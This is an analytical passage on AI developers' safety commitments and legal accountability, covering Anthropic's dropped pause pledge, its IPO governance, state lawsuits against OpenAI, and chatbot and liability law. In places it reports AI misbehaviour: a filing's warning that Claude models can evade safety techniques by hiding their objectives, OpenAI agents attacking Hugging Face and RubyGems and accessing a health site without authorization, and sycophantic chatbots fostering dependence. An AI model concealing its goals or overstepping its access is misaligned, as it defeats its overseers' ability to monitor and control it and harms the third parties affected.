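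Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders concluded Anthropic had broken its commitments. Strictly speaking, Anthropic amended a voluntary policy that it had always said it would update. But the promise to pause was useful only if Anthropic kept it when doing so became expensive, and the company withdrew it because of competition. Anthropic had issued three more versions of the policy by the end of May.

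### When a lone pause is pointless

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the change, telling Time that it made no sense for one company to pause while its competitors were "blazing ahead", and that Anthropic had to stay relevant to influence safety standards. By his argument, a careful company that paused alone would lose influence without making the world safer.

A simplified example shows when he would be right. Three developers are each about to release a dangerous model, and each release adds 2 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, for a total of about 6. One developer pauses. The other two take its customers and researchers, hurry to use their advantage, and now add 3 points each. The total is still about 6, so the pause has not reduced the risk, and the developer that paused has lost its business. If the other two had added only 2.5 points each, the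 total would have fallen to about 5, and the pause would have helped.

The argument is therefore strongest when rivals are close behind, less careful, and able to quickly take the customers of a company that pauses. It is weaker for a company with a clear lead, because if nobody else can build an equally dangerous model for a year, a pause by the leader delays the danger for everyone.

This argument is also weak for most of the harms in the lawsuits. If a chatbot worsens a user's delusions, its developer can protect that user by fixing or withdrawing the chatbot, unless the user moves to something worse. Courts give little weight to the excuse that competitors are just as careless. In a 1932 case about tugboats that lacked radios, a US appeals court held that a whole industry's usual practice can fall short of reasonable care.

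If all three developers in the example follow Kaplan's reasoning, each continues because it expects the others to, and the risk stays at 6 points, although a joint pause would have removed it. Mowshowitz described critics who asked why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic could not keep. Instead of dropping its promise, a developer that accepts Kaplan's argument can offer to pause if named competitors do the same and let outsiders check, but this depends on rivals agreeing or a government requiring them to.

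Anthropic's theory of how to improve the industry is also hard to reconcile with the argument. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a "Race to the Top", in which competitors copy one company's responsible practices. He tells new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in it. If one company's example influences competitors that much, a pause might influence them too. One possible answer is that competitors copy practices that help them recruit at little cost, and a long pause is expensive.

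### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI had written a similar exception into its rules ten months earlier. Its 2025 Preparedness Framework lets it relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without such safeguards, as long as OpenAI stays more protective than that developer.

OpenAI's clause is narrower in that it applies only after a competitor has released such a system, whereas Anthropic dropped its pause because of what it expected competitors to do. But Anthropic has a stricter approval procedure for one kind of decision. Both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve a Risk Report that relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's model adds relatively little to the danger other companies' models already pose, according to Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*.

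Rules like these can lower standards across the industry even when every company follows the rules. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic might both have safeguards rated 8 on a scale from 0 to 10. If a third company releases a dangerous model with safeguards at 4, OpenAI could lower its own to 5 and still be more protective than the third company. Anthropic could then point to two weaker competitors and argue that a model with safeguards at 5 adds little risk. The third company would see the leaders drop and have less reason to improve. Each company could truthfully report that its own step made only a small difference, because it measures that step against what the others have already done.

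### The statement calling Anthropic unsafe

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of scientists, lawyers and technology executives published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which says that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Their main charge is about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds better versions of itself without human guidance. They say Anthropic warns that such systems could escape human control but "races to build it first". They also say the company uses its safety reputation to court investors, has "quietly weakened its safety pledges", and has lobbied for regulation that serves its own interests.

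The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) called the coalition "rare", and the signers do hold very different views. They include the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI development under the name Beff Jezos, also signed (Constantin, *‘Not a safe AI company’*, 2026). Some signers run AI companies. Although they all think Anthropic does not deserve its reputation, they would probably disagree about what a safe AI company should do.

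The charge that Anthropic weakened its pledges is accurate about the pause. The claim that it did so quietly is harder to defend, because Anthropic announced version 3.0 on its website and Kaplan discussed it with Time. The company's statements to investors give some support to the charge that it is racing. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) interpreted Anthropic's core business plan as achieving recursive self-improvement, and read its filing as a warning that it would otherwise lose to its rivals.

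Amodei addressed much of this criticism in his November 30 essay. He denied that the Race to the Top means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". He conceded that staying ahead speeds up the whole field and that the company had made many mistakes, but argued that Anthropic had repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. In one well-documented case, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in February President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using its technology. This shows that Anthropic will lose business over a principle, though the dispute was about how a customer could use its models, not how soon to release them.

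### A delay without a rule

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training, the first and longest phase of training, for its next model until at least January. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that he called the step proactive and said no security incident had prompted it. The company would also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. Constantin (2026) added in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that more than 100 employees would move to safety work. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial".

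Accounts differ on what Anthropic had stopped. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described a pause in the general release of new advanced models, while Lotz described a delay in training. Withholding a finished model loses sales that a company could make immediately, whereas delaying training pushes back a product that customers cannot yet buy while the company keeps selling its current models.

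In February, Anthropic argued that pausing alone would not help, but in November it slowed down though no law or binding agreement required its competitors to do the same. These positions are easier to reconcile if a short delay barely reduces the company's lead. OpenAI had also paused some of its own training in September, so Anthropic had less reason to fear that its main rival would use the time to pull ahead. Amodei still wrote that stopping AI development would be "both infeasible and undesirable", but added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

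Under the 2023 rule, a pause would have lasted until the safeguards were finished, however long that took. In November, Anthropic's leaders instead chose when to slow down and for how long, and they can choose not to slow down next time.

### What Anthropic told investors

A company must file a registration statement describing its business and the risks to investors before it can sell shares to the public in the United States. Anthropic made its filing public on October 26, 2026. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the filing's risk section is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in the filing by Meta, Facebook's owner.

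Anthropic told investors that its Frontier Red Team examines each model before release for abilities that could help cyberattackers. It said that it may delay a model, restrict access to it, or withhold it from general use as a result. Sharma noted that the company makes these decisions case by case, so the filing does not commit it to any particular delay. The disclosure still makes restraint safer for the company, because shareholders who lose money when a model is late will have difficulty arguing that they were not warned.

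Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that Anthropic had warned that Claude models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives. The company said its ability to measure how well its models are aligned "may decline" as a result. Executives who rely on these measurements to approve releases may therefore have weaker evidence with each generation of models.

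Anthropic warned that no single insurer, and possibly not the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. But the company could pay for suits like the Raines' from its own funds, which Mowshowitz calculated at $131 billion before the share sale. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, published before the filing, an analyst named Rolfes expected harm between these extremes, with failures by AI agents costing investors money through legal liability, tighter regulation, slower launches and lost trust among business customers.

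Anthropic is a public benefit corporation whose purpose, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Its directors must balance this purpose, shareholders' financial interests, and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. They can therefore accept a loss to delay a model without breaching their duty to shareholders, but they can also decide that the balance favors a launch. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a minimum stake can sue over how directors strike this balance, so an injured user cannot. In its 2025 agreements with two states, OpenAI accepted a stricter rule that its directors may consider only the company's mission when deciding safety questions.

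### Who can stop a release at Anthropic

Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Anthropic divided control among several groups and created five classes of common stock, only one of which it sold to the public. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects and removes a majority of the board. The seven co-founders control a single special share that carries 50.1 percent of the vote on general shareholder matters.

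| Who | Power over a release | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer | Decide whether the risk assessment and the release plan are adequate | Need approval from the board and the trust when the case relies heavily on the danger from rivals' models |
| Board of directors | Can overrule or replace the CEO, and has a committee on safety and risk | Depends largely on staff for information |
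| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Chooses most directors and must approve some Risk Reports | Has no general power to halt a release |
| Co-founders as shareholders | Elect the remaining directors and decide most shareholder votes | Cannot elect or remove the trust's directors |
| Public shareholders | Vote on general matters | The founders can always outvote them |

Suppose the safety team asks for two more months of testing and the CEO refuses. If the Risk Report relies heavily on the argument about rivals' models, the trust can withhold its approval, the closest thing it has to a veto. Otherwise the trustees have to persuade the directors to intervene, or replace them with people who will. That could take weeks, and the launch might be days away. Sharma also asked who makes sure that management obtains the required approvals before it goes ahead.

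The founders cannot use their 50.1 percent of the votes to stop a launch directly either, because shareholders do not vote on individual products. Their influence over releases comes from their jobs. Dario Amodei is chief executive and a director, and his sister Daniela Amodei is president and chairs the board. The voting share makes their jobs more secure, although the trust's directors could still remove Dario Amodei as chief executive.

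The founders may have the advantage over the trust in a long dispute. Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that they can overrule the trust if employees, who have special voting shares for a few matters, side with them. He also thought the trust looked like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety. Lichtenberg reported that the trust's powers have no end date but can change by amendment. The founders lose their special vote if, for 90 days, fewer than three of them remain in the company that holds the share.

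Outside shareholders have little chance of enforcing the trust's terms. An investor or group must hold at least 10 percent of the relevant voting power for a year before suing and keep that stake throughout the case. Someone who first bought shares at the listing in November 2026 could not qualify before November 2027.

### What insulation from shareholders protects

The case for this arrangement is that it lets Anthropic's leaders accept a bad quarter. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) suggested that the arrangement could protect long-term research from investors who want faster returns. Shareholders who disliked the November delay, which came 11 days after trading began, could not replace the board. The founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, which they can do without losing their vote. If they keep that pledge, they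 will have less personal wealth at stake in any single launch.

But the same protection applies if the founders decide to hurry. At OpenAI, investors questioned whether adult mode was worth the risk to the company's reputation, and their objections may have helped end it. Anthropic's public shareholders could raise similar objections, but they could not threaten to vote the managers out. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* reports that Anthropic warned its structure may make it difficult for shareholders to replace directors and managers.

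How much this matters depends on what shareholders would do with more power. Those who bought at the listing had access to more than 90 pages of warnings, and the critics had published their statement the day before. The shares still closed 17 percent above the offer price, on a day when US stock indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Most of these buyers were probably hoping for growth, so in ordinary times the structure likely protects the company more from pressure to hurry than from pressure to wait. After a serious accident, shareholders might mostly push for caution instead, but they would have no effective vote.

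Anthropic still faces financial pressure even though it is insulated from shareholders' votes. Employees who own shares care about the price, and Mowshowitz estimates that the company has roughly $800 billion in computing commitments, which it can meet only if revenue keeps growing. But it could easily afford one delay. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion. If, for illustration, holding back a model for 90 days cost a tenth of that quarter's revenue, Anthropic would lose about $1.7 billion, or little more than 1 percent of its cash.

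Sharma proposed that boards work out such a figure before they approve a launch, decide in advance who can override a pause, and make that person record the reasons before the release. Anthropic could adopt these rules without giving outside shareholders any more votes. They would restore part of the 2023 policy's purpose, because an executive who wanted to launch over the safety team's objection would have to explain why in writing. Anthropic already had the trust when it gave up its commitment to pause in February 2026, so the trust alone was not enough to preserve that policy.

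## Government suits and laws that reach release decisions

Anthropic's outside shareholders have almost no way to stop a release, and its trustees have only an indirect one. Governments have stronger tools. A US state's attorney general, its chief legal officer, can sue a developer for misleading the public and ask a judge to restrict its future products. Lawmakers can set conditions that a chatbot must meet before people use it. At least nine states sued OpenAI between June and October 2026, including Florida, which asked a court to bar the company from developing new models without independent safeguards.

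### What a state has to prove

The parents in *Raine v. OpenAI* must prove that ChatGPT helped cause their son's death, but a state that sues under a consumer protection law can often win without proving what caused any particular death. Florida's law bans statements and omissions likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. The state could prove deception by showing that OpenAI called ChatGPT safe for teenagers when it was not.

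Evidence of rushed testing is more useful to a state than to a family. The Raines have to show that longer tests would have prevented their son's death. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) alleges, among other things, that OpenAI falsely represented that ChatGPT goes through adequate safety testing. To prove this, the state needs evidence of what OpenAI told the public and how it really tested, but not of what a longer test would have found.

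OpenAI can reply that many of its statements were too general to be false. It has called safety "core to our mission", and courts often treat such phrases as ordinary boasting. Numerical promises are easier to check. Florida alleges that OpenAI pledged 20 percent of its computing power to a team working on the control of advanced AI but gave it only 1 to 2 percent. The state may still struggle to show that this promise misled consumers, because few people choose a chatbot based on its maker's research budget.

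A family recovers for its own losses, while Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each willful violation. A violation counts as willful if the company should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. The state says that ChatGPT has millions of users in Florida, including tens of thousands of children under 13. If a court found one violation for each of 20,000 children, the maximum penalty would be $200 million, or less than two days of OpenAI's revenue at its August 2026 rate. If it found one for each of 3 million users, the maximum would be $30 billion, or about nine months of revenue. Courts rarely impose the maximum, but a company cannot easily estimate this risk.

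Families and states can both ask for an injunction, a court order to do something or to stop doing it. A company can usually end a family's suit by paying them, but a state is more likely to insist on changes to the product before it settles, and the company can be required to keep those changes in place for years.

### Florida v. OpenAI

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April 2026 over the shooting at Florida State University, according to Law360's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence*. On June 1 he filed a civil suit in Highlands County against five OpenAI companies and Sam Altman. Four of the suit's ten counts are under the state's consumer protection law. The other six are for negligence, gross negligence, two kinds of strict product liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, which is harm to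 a whole community that a court can order the defendant to end.

Florida's consumer protection counts look stronger than its negligence and product liability counts, which still face the problem of causation. Florida says ChatGPT's design injured the state's "general public", and it would have to prove this for people who used the chatbot in very different ways. The complaint is also vague about what a safer design would be. It suggests that OpenAI could have listened to its scientists and kept its safety teams, but these are management decisions and don't specify how to design a chatbot.

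The complaint's account of GPT-4o mostly repeats the one in the families' suits. It adds two allegations about earlier releases, both from an April 2026 New Yorker article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. The first is that Altman assured the board in December 2022 that a safety panel had approved many features of GPT-4, and that when the board asked for proof, it learned the panel had not approved some of them. The second is that in 2023 he told a senior colleague that the company's lawyers had said a new model did not need a safety review. When asked about this advice, OpenAI's general counsel replied that he was "confused where sam got that impression".

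The second allegation is unusual because it describes legal review in a release decision. If it is accurate, Altman cited legal advice as a reason to skip a safety check, and the company's top lawyer did not recognize the advice. That would help Florida show that OpenAI's public claims about careful testing were unreliable. But the allegation concerns a model older than GPT-4o, and Florida took it from a magazine. To prove it, the state would need the messages or testimony from the people who exchanged them.

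The defendants moved the case to federal court, and in September a federal judge in Fort Pierce sent it back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Florida had drafted its complaint anticipating this dispute. The complaint accuses OpenAI of breaking the federal law on children's online privacy, but only as an example of conduct that is unfair under Florida law, and it expressly disclaims any federal claim. The judge did not rule on whether OpenAI had done anything wrong.

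### The request to restrict new models

On September 28, two weeks after that report, Uthmeier asked the Highlands County court for a temporary injunction, which would apply while the case is still waiting for trial. Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, listed the orders he wanted. Several go beyond what the state had requested in June:

| Order | June complaint | September motion |
|---|---|---|
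| Stop collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent | Requested | Requested |
| Stop misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety | Requested | Requested, along with claims about reliability and accuracy |
| Limit human-like language and stop prolonging conversations | Covered only by a general request to end unfair practices | Requested |
| Keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT | Not requested, though the state objected to missing age checks | Requested |
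| Stop developing new models without independent safety guardrails | Not requested | Requested |

A ban on minors would require OpenAI to have dependable age checks before it could offer any new version in Florida. The order on development would apply before OpenAI had a finished model to release.

Florida supported this last request mainly with incidents involving OpenAI's agents, including the attack on Hugging Face, an attack on the coding service RubyGems, and an agent's unauthorized access to an Australian health department site. The motion also relied on an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases of problematic model behavior. Walker and Lotz (2026) noted in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* that most of the incidents examined so far are not known to have caused harm outside the companies.

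Altman had been calling for the industry to slow down, and Uthmeier's motion also described the request as one that the defendants "have publicly endorsed". OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, answered that safe development "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves" and that OpenAI would work with Florida and other states on policies for the entire industry and "not just one company". The distinction is reasonable, because a company can favor a slowdown that binds everyone and still oppose an order that lets its competitors continue. But it also lets OpenAI support limits in general while resisting the only one that a court was considering.

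Judges grant temporary injunctions sparingly. They ask whether the state is likely to win, whether waiting for a trial would cause harm that money cannot repair, and whether the order would serve the public. Florida courts may presume such harm when the state is enforcing its own law. The request about minors has a reasonable chance of being granted, at least in a narrower form such as mandatory age checks, because the June complaint is largely about teenagers.

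The request about new models is much harder to grant. The June complaint concerns ChatGPT's responses to users and OpenAI's public statements, while the incidents involve agents, some of which were not public products. OpenAI is based in California, and a county judge in Florida may hesitate to supervise research in another state. An injunction must also specify exactly what a company has to do, and "independent guardrails" does not specify who would approve a model or what test it would have to pass.

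By mid-October nobody had reported a ruling on Florida's request. The request did not stop OpenAI from releasing its next major model, GPT-6.2 Astra, seven weeks after the state filed it.

### The multistate investigation

States can demand documents before suing. In June 2026, OpenAI received a subpoena from a group of attorneys general investigating whether ChatGPT harms its users. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* that OpenAI promised to respond "constructively" and pointed to its age prediction, its tools for parents and its ban on advertising aimed at children. The attorneys general he contacted did not answer his questions.

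An attorney general can read a company's internal records before deciding whether the evidence justifies a suit, while a family normally has to file a suit and defend it against early motions before seeing them. Any records that OpenAI hands over on sycophancy and user retention may stay confidential unless a state uses them in court.

States have also started to investigate unreleased models, so holding a model back from the public does not protect a developer from this kind of inquiry. In August, the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena over the Hugging Face attack, which it blamed on an experimental OpenAI model running without reasonable controls.

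### Eight suits in one day

On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) compared the complaints in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* and found that the same lawyers were behind all of them and that they shared long identical passages. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming its products were safe when they were harmful. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent and of using sycophancy and imitated emotion to make people dependent on the chatbot.

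The states treat rushed testing as part of the deception. According to Bernard and Hendrix, they allege that whistleblowers and others inside OpenAI had given the company reason to know of the dangers, and that it still hurried from one model to the next with too little safety testing. They call several of its public commitments a façade, including its nonprofit status and its pledge of computing power for safety research. They also call its app's age rating, 12 or 13 and over, a false assurance to parents.

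The eight complaints increase the pressure on OpenAI, even though they share too much text to count as separate investigations that reached the same conclusion. Together with Florida's suit, they put similar claims before courts in nine states, each with its own penalties. OpenAI could win in eight of those states and still have to change ChatGPT because of the ninth. A company that sells one product nationwide may find it cheaper to apply the strictest order everywhere than to run a different version in each state.

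Iowa, unlike the other states, added a separate count over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. If that count succeeds, developers could be liable for the testing itself, which would give them a reason to secure their test environments as carefully as their public products.

The states have a recent model for this strategy in Meta's August settlement with states over teenagers' use of social media. Many of the claims against OpenAI resemble the ones Meta settled, and Meta's case may encourage OpenAI to settle too. But OpenAI has more room to argue that the states are trying to regulate speech, because many of the worst allegations against ChatGPT concern what it wrote, while the social media suits focused on features such as feeds and notifications.

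### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, is investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic. In mid-October the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed both companies, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Axios reported that the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). Anthropic has said the investigation could impose significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

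The FTC is relying on its general power over unfair and deceptive practices. It usually cannot fine a company for a first such violation, although it can under some specific rules, such as those on children's privacy. Its cases often end in a consent order, a binding agreement that commonly lasts 20 years. A company that breaks the order can be fined more than $50,000 per violation. The FTC acts after the conduct it objects to, but an order could also affect later releases by requiring, for example, that Anthropic document certain tests before each launch until the 2040s.

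### Laws on companion chatbots

State suits rely mostly on old laws about deception, but California has a newer law, SB 243, that deals with chatbots directly. It took effect on January 1, 2026, and covers "companion chatbots", meaning systems that respond in a human-like way, can meet a person's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service. Character.AI's app clearly fits the definition. ChatGPT probably does too, since it remembers earlier conversations and many people confide in it, but OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT is a general assistant.

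An operator may not let a companion chatbot talk to users without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referrals to crisis services, and the operator must publish it on its website. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind the user at least every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break.

SB 243 lets anyone harmed by a violation sue for an injunction, legal fees, and either their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The fixed minimum makes smaller claims worthwhile. If an operator left out the required reminders and 10,000 teenagers could show that they were harmed as a result, it would owe at least $10 million, even if none of them had lost enough to justify hiring a lawyer. The law also applies before release, because an operator needs the protocol before it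 opens the chatbot to users.

The condition on release is fairly light, however, because the operator writes its own protocol and no official has to approve it before launch. On the day he signed SB 243, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms. He objected that the bill might lead to a total ban on minors' use. Florida is now asking a judge for a similar ban.

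Since November 2025, New York has required companion chatbots to detect and respond to signs of suicidal thoughts. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, so a bereaved family cannot sue under it. Penalties of up to $15,000 a day still give operators a reason to fix a missing safeguard before anyone is hurt.

Minnesota has banned a single AI feature, "nudification", which creates fake nude images of real people. The law took effect on August 1, 2026. Musk's xAI asked a federal court to block it and lost twice, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). The second ruling, on September 4, keeps the law in force while the lawsuit continues. The court has not made a final decision on whether the law is valid, but a developer planning an image feature must comply with it in the meantime.

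### How the EU can restrict a model

The EU's AI Act comes closest to giving a regulator direct power over the release of a frontier model, although it does not require companies to get permission before a launch. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, report serious incidents, and assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which are risks that could affect public health, safety or society on a large scale. A chatbot that manipulated very many people might qualify, but a single user's illness would not.

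Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. It can require the developer to reduce any serious risk it finds, and to restrict the model in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. A company that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. At OpenAI's August 2026 revenue rate, 3 percent would be about $1.2 billion, or 11 days of revenue.

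For a company of that size, losing access to European customers would probably matter more than the fine. The Act applies before release, through required tests, and afterward, through the power to withdraw a model. It is weaker during development because it generally exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. That exemption may cover an incident like the Hugging Face attack. The state investigations in Alabama and Iowa suggest that American officials are trying to apply more general laws to the development stage.

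### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put it into national law. It treats software as a product, whether people install it or use it over the internet, so OpenAI could not defeat a European claim by calling ChatGPT a service. American courts have not yet settled whether software is a product.

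The directive also makes a defect easier to prove. Suppose Maria, the invented heart patient whose chatbot praised her for stopping her medicine, had lived in Spain and used a model released in 2027. If her husband presented a plausible claim, the court could order the developer to hand over relevant evidence, such as its tests of medical conversations. If the developer refused, the court would presume that the chatbot was defective. The court could also presume a defect if the technology made proof excessively difficult and the husband showed that a defect was likely. The developer could try to rebut either presumption.

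Under these rules, a rushed release does not excuse a developer from liability. In most member states, a company can escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. This defense depends on what experts could have found, not on what the company had time to look for, so a developer that skipped a well-known test of long conversations could not use it. The company also remains responsible for defects caused by its later updates, and a substantial change can count as a new product. GPT-6.2 Astra came out three weeks too early for the new rules to cover it, but a major update in 2027 could bring it under them.

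It is still somewhat unclear whether the directive covers harmful chatbot replies. The directive says that information is not a product, and in 2021 the EU's highest court ruled that printing dangerous health advice did not make an Austrian newspaper a defective product. A developer could compare its chatbot's reply to that advice. The husband could answer that the newspaper only carried one writer's mistake, while the chatbot generates its replies through a design that the developer chose and sells.

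This directive applies only after harm has occurred and sets no test that a model must pass before launch. European courts also tend to award much less than American juries, so the directive may influence a release less than the suits in California do. But it covers medically recognized psychological harm, and developers cannot exclude this liability by contract, so a warning in the terms of use will not protect them from these claims.

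### Congress and the state laws

US senators have proposed federal rules on both liability and access. In September 2025, Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would define AI systems as products and let injured people, states and the federal government sue over defective designs and missing warnings. That bill would apply mainly after harm had occurred. A month later, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors and require developers to install age checks before offering a companion to anyone.

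Neither bill appears to have become law. Walker and Lotz wrote in late September 2026 that the federal government was declining to enact guardrails for AI, which is one reason Florida's case matters as a test of how far states can act on their own.

Congress could also override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asking for a proposal to override them, with an exception for child safety. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 243 and the Minnesota ban remain in force unless Congress or a court overrides them.

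The wording of any override would determine how much legal pressure developers still faced. A law that canceled only rules written for AI could remove California's $1,000 minimum but leave Florida's suit intact, because Florida relies on a consumer protection law that applies to every business. If Congress also barred states from using such general laws against AI companies, the nine state suits would be in danger, and families' claims for negligence and defective products might be too.

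## Whether liability makes developers safer or only more guarded

The lawsuits and state laws that Congress might override compensate injured people and give developers a reason to prevent further injuries. How well they prevent injuries depends on how companies respond. A developer that expects to pay for harm may test longer and release later. It may instead test less, write less down and send awkward questions to its lawyers, so that future plaintiffs find little evidence to use against it.

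### What a delay is worth to the company

Suppose an AI company's safety team asks for eight more weeks of testing. Waiting would cost the company $160 million in profit and prevent $400 million of harm to users, so society would be $240 million better off. But if the company never has to pay for the harm, waiting only costs it money, so it releases the model.

Now suppose courts make the company pay a share s of the harm. Waiting then saves it s × $400 million, and it waits only if that exceeds $160 million, so s must be greater than 0.4. If s is 0.3, waiting would save the company $120 million, and it would still go ahead.

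In practice s, the share of the harm that the company pays for, can easily fall below 0.4. If half of the harm leads to claims, half of those claimants can prove that the chatbot caused their injury, and they settle for 60 percent of their losses, the company pays for 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 15 percent, of the harm. Insurance lowers the share further if the insurer charges the same premium whether or not the company delays the release.

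Punitive damages and lost reputation have the opposite effect. In the example, they would have to add more than $100 million to the $60 million the company already expects to pay. Lost reputation may matter more than punitive damages. The Yale law professor Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), cites several studies in which reputational damage from litigation was a stronger deterrent than the money a company had to pay.

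Lawmakers can also raise s directly. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, would make frontier developers strictly liable, allow class actions, and forbid contracts that force users into arbitration or make them waive their claims. More injured people could then sue, but strict liability alone would not help them prove causation, which is the hardest part of the *Raine* case.

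### When the harm is larger than the company

A company cannot pay more than it has, and Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that this weakens its incentive to prevent harm. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that causes $100,000 of liability the same as one that causes $30,000, because either would take everything. In his model, the socially optimal level of care minimizes the cost of care plus the expected harm. A company that can lose only its assets ignores any harm beyond them, so it takes too little care when the potential harm is larger than its assets.

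Ramakrishnan gives figures that show how this could affect an AI developer. A catastrophe would cause $200 billion of damage, the developer has $5 billion, and it can choose among three safety programs. The last two columns follow from his numbers, if the developer is strictly liable:

| Safety program | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Cost plus expected harm to everyone | Cost plus expected payment by the developer |
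|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

Society would choose the comprehensive program, and the developer chooses the basic one.

Shavell found that negligence works better than strict liability here, because a careful company owes nothing. If a court would accept the advanced program as reasonable care, the developer can spend $50 million on it and avoid liability, which is cheaper than the $60 million it expects to lose with the basic program. Ramakrishnan adds that under negligence, a company's top lawyer can argue that good testing may save the company from ruin. But if the court insisted on the comprehensive program, the developer would still choose the basic one and risk losing everything. With these figures,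 it would need more than $30 billion in assets before the comprehensive program was worth the money under negligence, and more than $37.5 billion under strict liability.

Anthropic, with $131 billion before its share sale, would pass either threshold, so limited assets weaken its incentive to prevent harm only for larger disasters. Character.AI, whose app and technology sold for a little over $50 million, would fall far short of both. Ramakrishnan also warns that a developer facing a ruinous judgment might gamble on a risky new model because it has little left to lose.

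### Making small accidents pay for large ones

Some disasters would leave nobody able to sue, so Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes making developers pay for that risk in advance, through punitive damages in smaller cases with similar causes.

An invented example shows the size of the awards this could require. A way of releasing models carries a 1 percent chance of an accident that a court can compensate and a one-in-a-million chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $10 million. The developer would pay for it only if the small accident happened, so the punitive award would have to be 100 times that expected cost, or $1 billion.

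Existing law is an obstacle to Weil's proposal. In his summary of it, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil acknowledges that punitive damages usually require malice or recklessness and that no precedent bases them on harm that did not happen. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. In reply to a reader, Weil conceded that his framework would work poorly if developers expected few small accidents before a large one. He has also written for the Institute for Law & AI that liability alone does not solve the shortage of safety research, because other companies benefit from it without paying for it.

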